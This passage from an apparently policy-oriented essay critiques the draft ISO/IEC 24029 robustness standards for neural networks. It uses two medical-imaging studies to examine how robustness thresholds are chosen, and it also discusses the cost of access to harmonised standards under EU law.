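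They compare two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One network detects kidney cancer in microscope images of tissue. Its developers trained it on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, tested it on images from Aachen, and tried six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and also tested it on American images, without adversarial attacks. Both studies measured robustness as a change in AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a healthy one.

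The two studies that Tamponi and colleagues compare show what researchers chose to test, not what each product needed, so they do not fully support the conclusion that small differences in context lead to very different assessments. The kidney network also received images from a new source, and somebody could attack a tuberculosis detector. The comparison is more convincing as a warning about the choice of test. Under the draft of Part 3, each developer could document one kind of robustness, set a threshold, pass and truthfully report that its network is robust, even though neither had run the other's test.

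As a remedy, they propose general standards to define principles, terms and the minimum evidence, and standards for each domain to list the perturbations that matter there and where they arise in the life cycle. European standards bodies would maintain the updatable repository described earlier, which would link each risk to recommended tests, metrics and thresholds, and to their limitations. Similar collections exist, but Tamponi and colleagues consider the OECD's out of date. The repository they propose would have a legal weakness, because new methods proposed by providers would be informative only. A provider who used one would gain no presumption of conformity until the standards bodies had formally adopted it.

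### Why one number would not fit every sector

The obvious defence of ISO/IEC is that any single threshold for all sectors would be arbitrary. If 2,000 people in a screening programme have tuberculosis, a 3-percentage-point drop in recall means 60 more missed cases. In a spam filter, the same drop lets through a few more unwanted messages. The starting level matters too. A fall in recall from 99 to 96 per cent quadruples the misses, while a fall from 70 to 67 per cent raises them by a tenth.

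This is a good reply to anyone who wants a universal number, but Tamponi and colleagues want guidance for each domain. The standardisation request supports them to some extent. It allows specifications for particular uses and calls for standards to offer at least a range of technical options, with advice on how to apply them. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's own Joint Research Centre instead prefers a few general requirements, with additions for individual sectors only where strictly necessary, but also wants the general ones to be clear enough to apply in practice.

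A general standard could resolve part of the disagreement by regulating the reasoning behind a threshold instead of its value. ISO/IEC could require every provider to translate the threshold into consequences, such as 60 missed cases, report a confidence interval, and explain why it left out each major kind of perturbation. The developers of both medical networks could meet those requirements, and readers would learn what each had not tested. Sector standards would still be useful for deciding whether 60 missed cases are acceptable, which needs doctors and patients as well as engineers.

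### Paying to read the standards

Outsiders can judge such reasoning only if they know what the standard requires. Tamponi and colleagues complain that copyright restricts access to standards, so researchers often rely on other definitions of robustness. The definition in this series is in the free sample of Part 1, but the clauses of Part 2 on proof techniques and the life cycle are not free. If a hospital advertises a detector as "assessed under ISO/IEC 24029-2", a patients' group has to buy the standard to find out everything the assessment involved, and copyright limits how much of the text the group can publish with its criticism.

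Drafts are not much easier to obtain. In Germany, ISO/IEC's 16-page draft of Part 3 costs 76.70 euros. In Finland, the public could comment on the draft until 6 April 2026, but the text can no longer be viewed there. Readers of the free Greek copy also need Part 2, because the draft incorporates some of Part 2's content as requirements.

Standards bodies get part of their income from sales, and these prices are trivial for a manufacturer. The objection is stronger when a standard helps decide whether a product is legal. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case mainly about toy safety, that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman has since handled a complaint related to AI standards. According to the case file, the complainant's representatives met the Commission in January 2025 to ask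 about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21.

If the EU recognises the planned standard on robustness as harmonised, the public will have a strong claim to read it. It is less clear how far that claim would extend to an ISO/IEC document that the European standard only cites. If the European standard cited Part 2 for its methods, it could therefore be open to everyone while readers still had to buy Part 2 to see some of the requirements.
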